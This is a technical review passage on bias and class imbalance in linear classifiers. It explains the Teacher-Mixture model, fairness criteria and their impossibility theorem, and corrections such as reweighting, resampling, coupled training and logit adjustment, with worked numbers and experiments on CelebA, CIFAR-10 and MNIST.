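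A classifier can be fair by one of these measures and unfair by the other. In the example above, 76% of group + and 24% of group − have positive labels. A classifier that makes no mistakes has a ratio of accuracies of 1, but it selects members of group − at 0.32 times the rate of group +. To select both groups at equal rates, a classifier would have to misclassify many people. Which ratio matters depends on the decision. In the drug example, a doctor wants the treatment to go to the patients it helps, even if their share differs between the sexes.

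Neither ratio is a legal test. Watkins and Chen trace the four-fifths rule to Californian guidance of 1972, where by one participant's account it was a compromise between supporters of 70% and of 90%. Regulators used it to decide which employers to examine further. US courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and a finding of discrimination also involves a causal link and the employer's justification. *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a 2026 Law360 report, describes a proposal, then under White House review, to rescind the federal hiring guidelines. In the Teacher-Mixture model, 0.8 is best read as a convenient reference value.

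### Two rules and one student

Bias arises most directly when the labelling rules differ. The blend of those rules that minimises the total loss is then closer to the rule that labelled more of the examples.

The compromise is explicit for squared loss, one of the convex losses the equations cover. If both clouds have the same centre and variance and the intercepts are zero, the coefficients A₊ and A₋ are proportional to the groups' shares of the data. With 10% of the data from group +, the student approaches 0.1w\*₊ + 0.9w\*₋ as the amount of data grows without limit. More data from the same mixture would not change the accuracies in this limit. At q_T = 0.8, they are 98% on the majority and 81% on the minority, which gives a disparate impact of 0.83. At q_T = 0.5, the minority's accuracy is 70% and the disparate impact is 0.72.

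Sarao Mannelli and colleagues find the same pattern with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, at n = d/2. Disparate impact falls below 0.8 when the rules are dissimilar and group + is small. When the groups have equal shares and are otherwise alike, the student is equally accurate on both, although its rule is still a compromise between theirs.

### Bias when one rule fits everyone

When q_T = 1 and the intercepts are equal, one linear rule is correct for both groups, and the student can represent it. A large gap between the groups can still remain if the rule is aligned with the shift vector and data are scarce.

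This happens because label frequencies are much easier to learn than the rule. Suppose group + makes up 10% of the examples, with alignments and variances of 0.5 as before. Only 29% of all labels are positive, since most examples come from the mostly negative group. A student that has learned only these frequencies always predicts "negative", which is correct for 76% of the majority and 24% of the minority.

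The next table gives the solutions to the equations for squared loss. The ridge penalty applies to the weights but not to the intercept, and the values of λ assume that the loss is half the squared error.

| n/d | Ridge penalty λ | Accuracy, group + (10%) | Accuracy, group − (90%) | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 24% | 76% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 55% | 78% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 65% | 73% | 0.89 |
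| 5 | 0 | 89% | 89% | 0.99 |

At n = d/2, adding the penalty raises overall accuracy from 72% to 76% but lowers accuracy on the minority by ten percentage points. The penalty shrinks the weights, which hold what the student has learned about the rule, but not the intercept, which can still encode the majority's most common label. The student's average output on group + is then negative, although three quarters of that group's true labels are positive. Someone who tuned the penalty on overall accuracy would choose the penalised student over the unpenalised one.

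With n = 5d, the gap has almost closed, although the groups' shares are unchanged. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues describe the bias at q_T = 1 as over-fitting to the larger group, and in their calculations the region with disparate impact below 0.8 also shrinks as n/d grows. The region disappears if the groups have equal variances, the intercepts are zero and the rule is unrelated to the shift vector. Each label is then equally common in both groups, so everything the student learns from a large group can apply to a small one.

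This makes an accuracy gap hard to interpret on its own. If the groups follow different rules, a single linear student will keep the gap however many examples it receives. If they follow the same rule, collecting more data from every group can be enough to close it.

### Equal numbers do not ensure equal accuracy

Balancing the groups' shares of the data works in the examples so far because the clouds have equal variances. When Sarao Mannelli and colleagues varied Δ₊ and Δ₋ separately, the two groups' accuracies differed even though the groups shared one rule and each made up half the data. When group + made up only 10% of the data, it still had the higher accuracy over a range of variances.

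Suppose group + is compact, with variance 0.1, while group − keeps its variance of 0.5. For squared loss with n = d/2 and no penalty, the equations give an accuracy of 93% on group + and 65% on group − when the groups are equally large. Group −'s accuracy is 0.70 times group +'s, which is below the 80% threshold even though the groups are equally large. If group + shrinks to 10% of the data, its accuracy is still 92%, compared with 71% for group −, which is now the majority.

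Sarao Mannelli and colleagues attribute this to the quality of a group's representation, and say that a tightly clustered group needs fewer examples. In the formula for accuracy, a group's variance matters relative to the distance between its centre and the decision boundary. Members of a compact group mostly lie on the same side of the boundary as their centre, so a student that classifies the centre correctly also classifies most of the group correctly. If the shared rule's boundary passed through both centres, the two groups would have the same accuracy whatever their variances.

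High accuracy on a compact group can therefore be misleading. In the 10% example, 94% of the labels in group + are positive, so answering "positive" for every member would beat the student's 92%. The student recognises fewer than a quarter of the group's negative cases. If the negative cases are patients whom a drug would harm, the student serves the group well only when judged by average accuracy.

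In the model, greater variability is a reason to collect more data from a group, possibly more than its share of the population. Medical researchers sometimes argued the opposite, justifying the exclusion of women from drug trials on the ground that hormonal changes made their responses more variable. But changing the proportions alone may not help much. In the example above, raising the diffuse group's share of the data from 50% to 90% improves its accuracy by only six points, because the total number of examples is still half the number of dimensions.

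### Separate classifiers can make things worse

If mixing two groups causes the problem, one could split the data and train a separate classifier for each group. Each classifier would then have to learn only one rule, but it would have fewer examples to learn from. The smaller group's classifier would lose the most. If that group makes up 10% of the data, its classifier would lose 90% of the examples.

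Joint training helps the smaller group when the benefit of the larger group's data outweighs the error caused by the difference between the two groups' rules. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call this positive transfer. The table shows the trade-off in a simple case where both clouds have the same centre and variance, the rules overlap by q_T = 0.8, and the students minimise squared error with no penalty. It gives accuracy on the group with 10% of the data, and n is the total number of examples from both groups.

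| n/d | One student for both groups | Separate student for the small group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 56% |
| 5 | 78% | 66% |
| 40 | 81% | 87% |

With little data, most of the separate student's error comes from training on too few examples. At n = 40d it has four examples per dimension and keeps improving, while the joint student cannot exceed about 81% accuracy because its blend contains too much of the other group's rule. The choice between the two students changes the larger group's accuracy by less than half a point in every row.

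In the full model, which has distinct centres, joint training also fails when the dataset is very small, because of the label-frequency problem from the previous example. At the settings Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used (a 10% share for group +, alignments of 0.2 and variances of 0.5), 61% of group + and 39% of group − have positive labels. As n/d approaches zero, a student trained only on group + learns to answer "positive" and is right 61% of the time, while a joint student learns to answer "negative", the more common label in the majority group, and is right about group + only 39% of the time.

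Joint training is therefore most useful at intermediate dataset sizes. In a 2024 conference poster, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues report that this range widens as the two rules become more alike. Within it, the larger group can also gain a little accuracy. As an alternative to one student or two independent ones, they propose training a pair of classifiers with a penalty on the difference between their weights.

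### Celebrity photographs and medical bills

To see whether group share has a similar effect outside the model, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They reduced it to 20,000 images to make the data scarce. As inputs, they used features extracted from these images by Xception, an image network already trained on ImageNet. They divided the images into two groups by whether the person wore lipstick, and the task was to predict wavy hair.

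They then discarded more images until the ratio of positive to negative labels was the same in both groups. They used logistic regression with a ridge penalty and chose the penalty's strength by cross-validation from 30 values between 0.001 and 1,000. They varied each group's share of the data while keeping the size of the dataset fixed, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Each group had the lower error when it made up most of the data, and the two error curves crossed in between, as they do in the model.

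Equalising the label frequencies removed one explanation for the accuracy gap in CelebA. In the Teacher-Mixture model, two groups with equal variances, equal label frequencies and the same rule have equal accuracy, whatever their shares of the data. The remaining gap must therefore come from different rules, different variances or something the model omits, and the experiment does not show which.

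The agreement is also limited to the shape of the curves. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues chose wavy hair because its result was neatly symmetric. For other attributes, the curves crossed at a different point or not at all. They report that the model can reproduce all of these patterns with suitable settings, which shows that it is flexible. A stronger test would be to estimate the variances, alignments and rules from the photographs and then predict each group's error, as Canatar and colleagues did for kernel regression on handwritten digits.

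A second dataset, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, has only about 150 features per person. The groups were people above and below the middle of the age range, and the label recorded whether a person's medical spending exceeded a threshold. The two groups' errors again crossed as their shares changed, so the pattern is less likely to depend on image features or very high dimension.

### Harms without an error gap

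Two round clouds cannot represent a real group that may vary widely in some measurements and hardly at all in others. The previous section showed how much the error can depend on these directions of high and low variance. Real data also contain proxies, such as a postcode that partly reveals someone's ethnicity. In the model, the inputs are related only through the separation of the two centres. The rules are linear and the loss is convex, so the equations do not cover a deep network that learns its own features and could represent both rules at once.

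The analysis also requires known groups. The student can learn without group labels, but anyone calculating disparate impact needs them and must have chosen the relevant groups. For example, a classifier that is equally accurate for men and women may still be much less accurate for older women.

A more basic limitation is that the teacher-student setup treats the teacher's labels as correct by definition. Suppose doctors have long failed to diagnose a disease in one group, and a hospital trains a classifier on their records. In the Teacher-Mixture model, the doctors' lower rate of diagnosis would be part of that group's true rule. A student that reproduced both groups' rules perfectly would have a disparate impact of 1, yet it would still miss the patients whom the doctors missed.

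## Can reweighting, resampling or coupled training restore balance?

Whether a correction restores balance depends on which quantity has to be equal. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues compare the ratio of accuracies used so far with other measures from the fairness literature.

| Criterion | What must be the same in both groups |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of people who receive a positive prediction |
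| Equal opportunity | The share of truly positive people who receive a positive prediction |
| Equal accuracy | The share of people whose prediction is correct |
| Equalised odds | The share of positive predictions among the truly positive, and also among the truly negative |
| Predictive parity | The share of positive predictions that are correct |

Each fairness criterion requires some outcome to be independent of group membership. For statistical parity the outcome is the prediction, for equal accuracy it is whether the prediction is correct, and for equal opportunity it is the prediction among people whose true label is positive. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. The mutual information between the outcome and the group therefore measures, on a common scale, how far the predictions are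 from meeting each criterion.

The mutual information between the prediction and the group depends on the groups' relative sizes as well as the disparity between them. If a classifier selects 76% of one group and 24% of the other, the mutual information is 0.2 bits when the groups are equally large, but less than 0.08 bits when the first group makes up only 10% of the population. Mutual information is a good way to compare corrections on one dataset, but a low value can mean only that one group is small.

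### Two weights on the loss

The simplest correction multiplies each example's loss by a weight. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues use one weight to set the relative importance of the two groups and another for the two labels. They solve the Teacher-Mixture model for different combinations of these weights and calculate each criterion's mutual information.

In the easiest case, one choice of weights satisfies all five criteria. In the earlier example with unlimited data, 10% of examples come from the minority, group +, the two labelling rules overlap by 0.8, and half of each group has positive labels. Without weights, the student is 98% accurate on the majority and 81% on the minority. If each minority example counts nine times, the student learns a rule halfway between the two and is 90% accurate on both groups, but overall accuracy falls from 96% to 90%.

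When the groups have different shares of positive labels, meeting one criterion does not guarantee meeting another. Suppose two equally large groups share one rule, and 76% of group + and 24% of group − are positive, as in the previous section's example with alignments and variances of 0.5. Let the student's output equal the teacher's plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. By symmetry, the student is 79% accurate on each group, but it recognises 81% of the positive members of group + and only 70% of those in group −, because the latter tend to lie closer to the decision boundary.

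Putting more weight on positive labels raises the student's intercept. Raising it by 0.5 brings the student closer to equal opportunity, since it correctly classifies 93% of the positives in group + and 88% in group −. But it also makes the accuracies less equal, at 82% and 68%, because the extra positive predictions are more often correct in group + than in group −.

Low mutual information does not guarantee a useful classifier either. With enough weight on positive labels, the student predicts "positive" for everyone, which makes its predictions independent of the group and satisfies statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. Any search over the weights therefore has to take accuracy into account too.

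### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Part of this conflict would remain under any training method. Let π be the share of a group that is truly positive, TPR the share of those people who receive a positive prediction, and FPR the share of truly negative people who receive one. The fraction of positive predictions that are correct is

π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR].

Equalised odds requires TPR and FPR to be the same in both groups. If π differs between the groups, the fraction above differs too, unless FPR or TPR is zero. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, a positive prediction is right 93% of the time in a group where π is 76%, but only 56% of the time where π is 24%. A classifier with both true and false positives therefore cannot satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity when π differs between the groups. This is the best-known form of the impossibility theorem.

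Statistical parity conflicts with equalised odds even more sharply. The share of positive predictions in a group is π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, where π is the fraction of the group whose true label is positive. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different π, their shares are equal only when TPR = FPR, in which case the prediction carries no information about the true label.

The theorem still allows some criteria to hold together. The classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds and equal accuracy. Equal opportunity and predictive parity are also compatible. For example, both groups could have a TPR of 80% and positive predictions that are right 90% of the time, if the FPR were 28% in one group and 3% in the other. The theorem does not apply when the true rates are equal or the classifier is perfect. It also concerns exact equality, so it does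 not rule out a classifier that violates several criteria only slightly. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues measure the conflict between two criteria in a given dataset by calculating how much the mutual information for one grows at the weights that minimise it for the other.

### One classifier per group, joined by a penalty

When the groups follow different rules, weights can only decide which group bears more of the error. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues instead train one classifier on each group and add the penalty

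(γ/2)‖W₊ − W₋‖²

to the total loss. With γ = 0, the classifiers are independent, and the small group's classifier learns only from that group's few examples. As γ → ∞, the two weight vectors become equal, as in the single student. In between, each classifier can follow its own group's rule and still borrow from the other's data.

For squared loss, when both clouds have the same centre and variance, the small group's classifier is a weighted average of two noisy estimates, one of each group's rule, and the penalty sets the weights. The next table extends the earlier comparison, again with a rule overlap of 0.8, and gives the accuracy on a group with 10% of the data.

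| n/d | One student for both groups | Separate students | Coupled students, best γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 66% | 79% |
| 20 | 81% | 79% | 86% |
| 40 | 81% | 87% | 89% |

Coupling helps most when the single and separate students perform about equally well. At n = 5d, the small group has too few examples to correct much of what coupling carries over from the other group, and at n = 40d it has nearly enough to train a good classifier without coupling. The best γ stays between about 1.1 and 1.3 in all three rows (for inputs of variance 1 and a loss of half the squared error), so one could tune it without knowing exactly how much data is enough.

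In the full model, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues find that coupling can achieve a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than reweighting. Their test on the CelebA photographs gave a similar result. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because CelebA's group labels are complete and the researchers chose the groups for the experiment.

The most serious practical objection to coupled training is that it requires group labels at prediction time, to choose which classifier to apply to each new person. Reweighting requires them only during training. The labels may be missing, and using them may be unlawful. In the United States, for instance, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes.

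Sarao Mannelli and colleagues find that the method tolerates wrong group labels for up to about a quarter of the examples. One might therefore infer the group from the inputs. In the earlier Teacher-Mixture example, someone who knew the shift vector could do this with only 8% errors. This helps when labels are noisy or missing, but it does not answer the legal objection, because a classifier that infers someone's sex and then applies a different rule still treats the sexes differently.

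### When the rare group is a class

Most research on imbalance concerns rare classes, such as a disease that few patients have. In this case the group is the label itself. Coupled training can't be used, because choosing the right classifier for an example would require already knowing its label.

Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) use the replica method to solve a model of two-class learning with imbalanced data in *Restoring balance*. The two classes have the same covariance matrix but slightly different centres. The student is a support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises examples lying on the wrong side of the boundary or within a chosen margin of it. In high dimension, the student's outputs on each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and three numbers determine performance: the distance between the two average outputs, their common variance, and the student's threshold,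 which imbalance affects most.

This explains why some popular measures fail to detect the problem. Suppose the two classes' average outputs are two standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between them, the student is 84% accurate on each class. If imbalance moves the threshold by 1.5 standard deviations, accuracy drops to 31% on the rare class and rises to 99% on the common one. When 5% of test examples are rare, overall accuracy rises from 84% to 96%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random positive example receives a higher score than a random negative one, stays at 92% because it does not depend on the threshold. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' accuracies, falls from 84% to 65%. Loffredo and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy to compare corrections.

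The corrections they compare all give the two classes equal total weight in the training loss. Undersampling discards examples of the common class, while random oversampling repeats examples of the rare one. Repeating every rare example c times has the same effect on the training loss as multiplying its loss by c, so random oversampling and reweighting are one method in the theory. Undersampling and reweighting can also be combined. With 100 rare and 1,000 common examples, one could keep 550 common examples and weight each rare one by 5.5.

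Full undersampling was never the best choice in the calculated cases. Full oversampling did best under mild imbalance, and a mixture of the two did best under severe imbalance. The best proportions also depend on the amount of data, the similarity of the classes and the margin. The result for undersampling is consistent with *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026), which proves an error bound whose main term is larger for undersampling than for oversampling, because undersampling discards data from the common class.

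The theory uses only the means and covariances of the data, so it can be tested without fitting the outcome. With values measured from real images, it quantitatively predicted balanced accuracy for odd against even digits, pullovers against shirts, and straight against wavy hair. The agreement was only qualitative for zeros against ones, whose covariances differ more than the theory allows. Loffredo and colleagues also tried adding new examples from a generative model trained on the rare class instead of repeating existing ones, which did better than random resampling on handwritten digits.

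They also report that a larger margin raises the best achievable accuracy but makes accuracy more sensitive to class imbalance. With a very large margin, the student does little better than chance unless the training classes are almost exactly equal in size.

### Models that fit every training example

Reweighting can stop working when a model has more parameters than training examples. Such a model can fit every example and then keep reducing the cross-entropy loss towards zero by scaling up its parameters. Multiplying some terms of the loss by nine has little effect if every term can approach zero. With long training, a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, whether or not the loss is reweighted.

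Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, calculate what happens there. Their classes are Gaussian clouds with centres at right angles to one another, and, unlike in the proportional limit, the number of examples stays fixed while the dimension grows. For two classes and no intercept, the rare class's error approaches

Φ(−s√N₁ / √(1 + N₂/N₁)),

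where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of rare and common examples and s is the signal strength of the rare class.

With s = 1 and ten examples of each class, the error is about 1%. Raising the number of common examples, N₂, to 1,000 while keeping the ten rare ones increases it to 38%. This happens because the classifier's weights are a sum over the training examples, and the noise from the 1,000 common examples swamps the signal from the ten rare ones. Undersampling the common class would help. Learning an intercept in the usual way makes the classifier even worse, and the error on the worst class approaches 100% as the dimension grows.

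Mor and Carmon compare three changes to the training procedure that can avoid this:

- **Margin adjustment** demands a wider margin for rarer classes. In the example, with equal signal strengths and the best setting, it lowers the error from 38% to under 0.1%, so the extra common examples become an advantage and undersampling never helps.
- **Logit adjustment** trains the classifier as usual and afterwards subtracts a constant from each class's score, with a larger constant for commoner classes. The customary constant is proportional to the logarithm of the class size. If the model learns an intercept, the theory recommends one proportional to the size itself.
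- **Class-dependent temperature** divides each class's score by its own constant during training. With two classes it has no effect on the final boundary. With three or more, there are datasets on which its worst-class error is close to 50% for every setting, while that of margin adjustment is close to zero.

When all classes have equally strong signals, well-tuned logit adjustment is at least as good as margin adjustment, but margin adjustment can be better when the rarer classes have stronger signals. The timing of logit adjustment also matters, because adding its constants to the training loss eventually leads to the same widest-margin boundary as ordinary training. The weights keep growing during training, which makes any fixed constant negligible.

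Mor and Carmon tested these predictions on CIFAR-10 images, with between 5 and 500 examples per class. Most held for a kernel classifier that used features from CLIP, a network already trained on images and captions. They held less well when CLIP was trained further too. In that case, class-dependent temperature did about as well as margin adjustment, though it was more sensitive to its setting. The recommended logit adjustment beat the customary one in only one of three tests. One possible reason is that the theory assumes training continues forever. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) finds that reweighting strongly favours rare classes early in training, before the effect described here removes its benefit.

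### Is an equal split the best one?

*Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection* (Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal class sizes, the usual target of resampling, are generally not the best choice when the rare class consists of anomalies. In its model, all inputs come from a single Gaussian, and a linear teacher labels as anomalies all those beyond a boundary set away from the centre. The boundary's position fixes the natural share of anomalies, which is 16% if the boundary lies one standard deviation from the centre. One can then choose a different share for the training set and calculate the overlap between student and teacher.

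Training with anomalies at their natural share never gave the best student. When anomalies are very rare in the training set, a student that classifies everything as normal makes few mistakes. A vast number of weight vectors classify this way, so a noisy training process is likely to end at one of them. With a more balanced training set, such a student makes many more mistakes, so training forces it to learn the direction of the boundary.

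The best share of anomalies was close to 50% in the cases they plotted, but it could be higher or lower depending on the natural share, the amount of data and the noise in training. They attribute this to two opposing effects. Anomalies are more informative because they cluster near the boundary, which favours including more of them. At a natural share of 16%, an anomaly is 5.3 times as likely as a normal example to lie in a thin layer next to the boundary. But if the boundary is far from the centre, many wrong boundaries fit in the wide empty region between the typical normal examples and the anomalies. Additional normal examples help to fill that region.

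In Pezzicoli and colleagues' model, the importance of the exact share depends on the noise, which corresponds roughly to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Performance is good and hardly changes with the noise up to a certain level, beyond which performance declines and a poor choice of share does more harm. They found results consistent with the theory in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on images of industrial defects.

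### Choosing among the corrections

Across these models, a severe imbalance should be corrected, but overall accuracy is a bad guide to correcting it. Loffredo et al. and Pezzicoli et al. both prefer balanced accuracy. Pezzicoli et al. add that precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, is a better guide to whether the student has learned the right threshold.

Results on reweighting appear to disagree because they depend on whether the student can fit all the training data. If a penalty or limited capacity keeps the training loss above zero, the weights affect the final classifier, as they do in the Teacher-Mixture model. If the student fits all the data and trains for long enough, margin or logit adjustment is the better choice. The results on undersampling are compatible because they similarly depend on the training method. Undersampling protects a maximum-margin classifier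 from the noise of the majority class, but a method that uses all the data well does better.

Papers differ on the best target ratio. Loffredo and colleagues calculate that balanced accuracy peaks at equal numbers, but their classes have identical covariances, so neither is more informative. Pezzicoli and colleagues conjecture that the best ratio would also move away from 50% for two separate clouds if one had a smaller variance. Unequal variances produced unequal accuracy in the Teacher-Mixture model, even with equal numbers. It is therefore sensible to start from an even split and tune the ratio on held-out data, especially when training is noisy.

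Results on class imbalance don't automatically carry over to spurious features, even though the two problems look alike and researchers often apply the same corrections to both. Mor and Carmon cite a 2022 proof by Wald and colleagues that no method that fits all the training data can generalise well on over-parameterised Gaussian mixtures with a spurious feature. Mor and Carmon's own results indicate that class imbalance does not impose this limit.

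## Why is a spurious feature learned first?

The Teacher-Mixture results so far describe the student at the end of training. Jain and colleagues analyze how the student changes during training in the same model. They keep the two Gaussian clouds and their linear teachers, but train a linear student by online gradient descent on the squared error, using a new example at each step. The order parameters then follow equations that can be solved exactly, and the solution closely matched simulations with 1,000 input dimensions.

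The model can also represent a spurious correlation. Suppose the two clouds are equally large, have the same variance Δ and follow the same teacher. If the teacher is slightly aligned with the shift vector, most labels are positive in one cloud and negative in the other. A student can then do well just by recognising the cloud, although the label depends only on the teacher's output. The shift vector is the spurious feature and the teacher's direction is the core feature. The minority examples are those whose label differs from most others in their cloud.

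### Two directions, two speeds

Each example changes the student's weights in proportion to the input x, so the weights adjust fastest in directions where the inputs are large. Let v now be the squared length of the shift vector divided by d. This ratio was 1 in the earlier examples. Along the shift vector, the mean square of the inputs is v + Δ, where v comes from the distance between the centres and Δ from the scatter around them. In every perpendicular direction, the mean square is only Δ.

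Let M(t) be the student's alignment with the shift vector (written m earlier) after td examples. Averaging the weight change as in the introduction gives

dM/dt = η(v + Δ)(M∞ − M),

where η is the learning rate and M∞ is the final alignment. If the student starts with all its weights at zero, the solution is

M(t) = M∞(1 − e^(−η(v+Δ)t)).

The same steps give the student's overlaps with the two teachers:

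R±(t) = R±∞(1 − e^(−ηΔt)) + k±(e^(−ηΔt) − e^(−η(v+Δ)t)).

Here k± = μ±M∞/v, where μ± are the teachers' alignments with the shift vector. If the clouds have different variances, Δ is the average of those variances, weighted by each cloud's share of the data.

The first term of R± describes the slow learning of the teacher. The second is a temporary side effect of learning the shift vector. Because that vector points slightly towards the teacher, a student that has learned it has a small overlap k± with the teacher. This overlap appears through the fast exponential and fades through the slow one as the student learns the teacher.

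The timescale is therefore 1/(η(v + Δ)) for the spurious feature and 1/(ηΔ) for the core feature. The core feature's timescale is longer by a factor of 1 + v/Δ, which depends only on how widely the inputs vary. How often the spurious feature predicts the label correctly affects how much weight it receives, but not how quickly the model learns it.

### What fades and what remains

In Jain and colleagues' main example, v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. The timescale is 1/(0.5 × 16.1) ≈ 0.12 for the spurious direction and 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20 for the core one, so the student learns the spurious direction about 160 times faster. With 1,000 dimensions, these timescales correspond to about 120 and 20,000 examples. The spurious feature alone classifies 90% of examples correctly, which implies a cosine of only 0.10 between the teacher and the shift vector.

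The next table gives the values from their equations for a student that starts at zero.

| Examples seen | Cosine with shift vector | Cosine with teacher | Accuracy on the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2d | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0% |
| 5d | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0% |
| 20d | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.5% |
| 100d | 0.17 | 0.97 | 14% |

According to Jain and colleagues, the student first aligns almost perfectly with the shift vector, then turns away from it and aligns almost perfectly with the teacher. The cosines support this description, but it is incomplete because the student still misclassifies 86% of the minority at the end, and its overall accuracy has risen only from 90% to 91%.

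M(t) reaches 0.80 early and stays there, but the cosine with the shift vector drops because the rest of the weight vector grows. M is also the student's average output on the mostly positive cloud. At first, this output comes entirely from the shift vector. By the end, the teacher's direction contributes 0.45 of the 0.80 and the shift vector contributes 0.35.

That remainder persists because of the squared loss. The average label in the mostly positive cloud is 0.8, and the student lowers its loss by matching this average. To match it using the teacher's direction alone, the student would have to scale up those weights, which would push many outputs far from +1 and −1 and so increase the loss. Using the shift vector to make up the rest of the average adds less loss. The extra 0.35 moves the decision boundary far enough that most minority examples fall on the wrong side. Even with a very small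 learning rate, the final accuracy on the minority would be 12%. The teacher classifies every example correctly, so these errors come from the loss rather than the limits of a linear classifier.

A small difference in weights can therefore mean a large difference in behaviour. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues report a similar effect in a deep network in *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025). They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the majority of a two-class dataset with a minority of about 3%, and then continued training on all the data. The weights moved by only 0.6% of their length, but this took an average of 469 epochs (passes through the data) over 30 runs. The gradients are tiny near the majority-only solution, so training can appear to have finished when the network has barely begun to fit the minority.

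### How the groups' losses cross

In the fairness version of the model, the clouds represent two groups of people with similar but not identical rules. Jain and colleagues measure bias as the difference between the groups' losses. They begin with clouds that share a centre, so v = 0 and there is no spurious feature.

The loss at first falls faster on the group with the higher variance. If the rules are similar and the learning rate is small, the ratio of the two speeds is roughly the ratio of the groups' standard deviations. At the end of training, however, the student is better aligned with group +'s teacher if

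ρ√Δ₊ > (1 − ρ)√Δ₋,

where ρ is group +'s share of the data. Each side measures how strongly a group pulls the weights towards its own rule. A group pulls harder if its examples are more frequent or its inputs are larger. The difference between the final overlaps, R₊∞ − R₋∞, is proportional to (1 − q_T)(ρ√Δ₊ − (1 − ρ)√Δ₋), so it disappears when the rules are identical.

In one example, group + makes up 80% of the data and has variance 0.1, while group − has variance 1. The rules overlap by 0.9, and η = 0.1. At first, the loss on group − falls three times as fast as the loss on group +. It reaches a minimum of 0.43 after about 35d examples, then rises to 0.67. The loss on group + falls steadily to 0.54, and the two losses cross at about 86d examples. The condition predicts the final order, because 0.8 × √0.1 ≈ 0.25 is greater than 0.2 × 1.

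The loss on group − rises because the student's weights become too large for it. For a group with variance Δ, the best value of Q, the squared length of the weight vector, is 2/(πΔ), which is 0.64 for group − and 6.4 for group +. The inputs in group − are widely scattered, so small weights are enough to give outputs near +1 and −1. As the weights grow to suit group +, the compact majority, the outputs on group − overshoot those values.

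The groups' accuracies do not show this crossing. When the clouds share a centre, a group's accuracy depends only on the angle between the student and that group's teacher. The ratio R₊/R₋ is constant for a student that starts at zero, so group + has the higher accuracy throughout. After 30d examples, group + has a loss of 0.70 and an accuracy of 91%, while group − has a loss of 0.43 and an accuracy of 89%. At that point, someone who judged fairness by loss would identify the wrong group as disadvantaged.

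If the clouds have different centres, the student first learns the shift vector, in an extra early phase. In this phase, it favours the group that is larger and has more lopsided labels, which is often the more compact one. In an example with v = 100, group + makes up 75% of the data and has variance 0.1, compared with 0.5 for group −. Labels are positive for 67% of group + and 56% of group −. The clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin, so when the student uses the shift vector to predict "positive" for the larger group, it predicts "negative" for the smaller one. After d examples, the loss is 0.89 on group + and 1.09 on group −, which is worse than the loss of 1 from always outputting zero.

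Group − then catches up because of its higher variance, and after 150d examples it has the lower loss, 0.54 compared with 0.57 for group +. In the final phase, the condition on ρ√Δ₊ determines which group has the lower loss, and the losses settle at 0.45 for group + and 0.62 for group −. The loss curves cross twice, so neither the first phase nor the last shows which group had the higher loss in between.

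The learning rate can also affect which group ends up with the lower loss. With a small rate, it is the group whose teacher is better aligned with the student. A larger rate adds noise to the weights, which raises the loss more for the group with higher variance, so that group can end up with the higher loss even if its teacher is better aligned with the student.

### Tests on digits, objects and faces

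Jain and colleagues tested the crossings on real images. For MNIST, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units online on squared error. The digits 0 to 4 formed one group and 5 to 9 the other. They rotated some images in each group, using a different angle for each, and the network had to detect whether an image was rotated. This let them control the model's main quantities separately. The difference between the two angles set the similarity of the rules, the share of rotated images set the label frequencies, and scaling the pixel values changed a group's variance.

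In the first test, half of each group was rotated. Group + made up 10% of the data, and its standard deviation was five times that of group −. Averaged over 100 runs, the network favoured group + early and group − later. The theory predicts this final order because group +'s share of the data times its relative standard deviation (0.1 × 1) is less than group −'s (0.9 × 0.2). When 30% of one group and 70% of the other were rotated instead, the network favoured group − first, then group +, then group − again, so the two groups' curves crossed twice.

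The CIFAR-10 experiment used the same architecture and divided eight image classes into two groups of four, each with two positive and two negative classes. Average brightness replaced variance. In 100 runs for each arrangement of the classes, the darker group needed a larger share of the data to reach the same final loss, and this share increased with the difference in brightness. A further 10 runs tracked the curves during training. When the darker group made up 80% of the data, the network was biased towards the brighter group first and the darker one later. The curves for different shares almost coincided for most of training, which supports the prediction that a group's share matters only late.

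In the CelebA experiment, Jain and colleagues added one layer to a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and trained only that layer, online and with cross-entropy. In each pair of attributes they chose, one was the label and the other defined the groups. Over four runs per pair, the groups' accuracies crossed when the network predicted eyeglasses with groups defined by bags under the eyes, fringes with groups defined by blurriness, or youth with groups defined by blond hair. The accuracies did not cross for several other pairs.

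The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments are the stronger tests of the theory because the researchers changed a quantity and checked the predicted effect. The CelebA experiment shows only that crossings occur in an ordinary fairness dataset. The researchers did not estimate the groups' variances or rules for CelebA, so they had no prediction of which pairs would cross.

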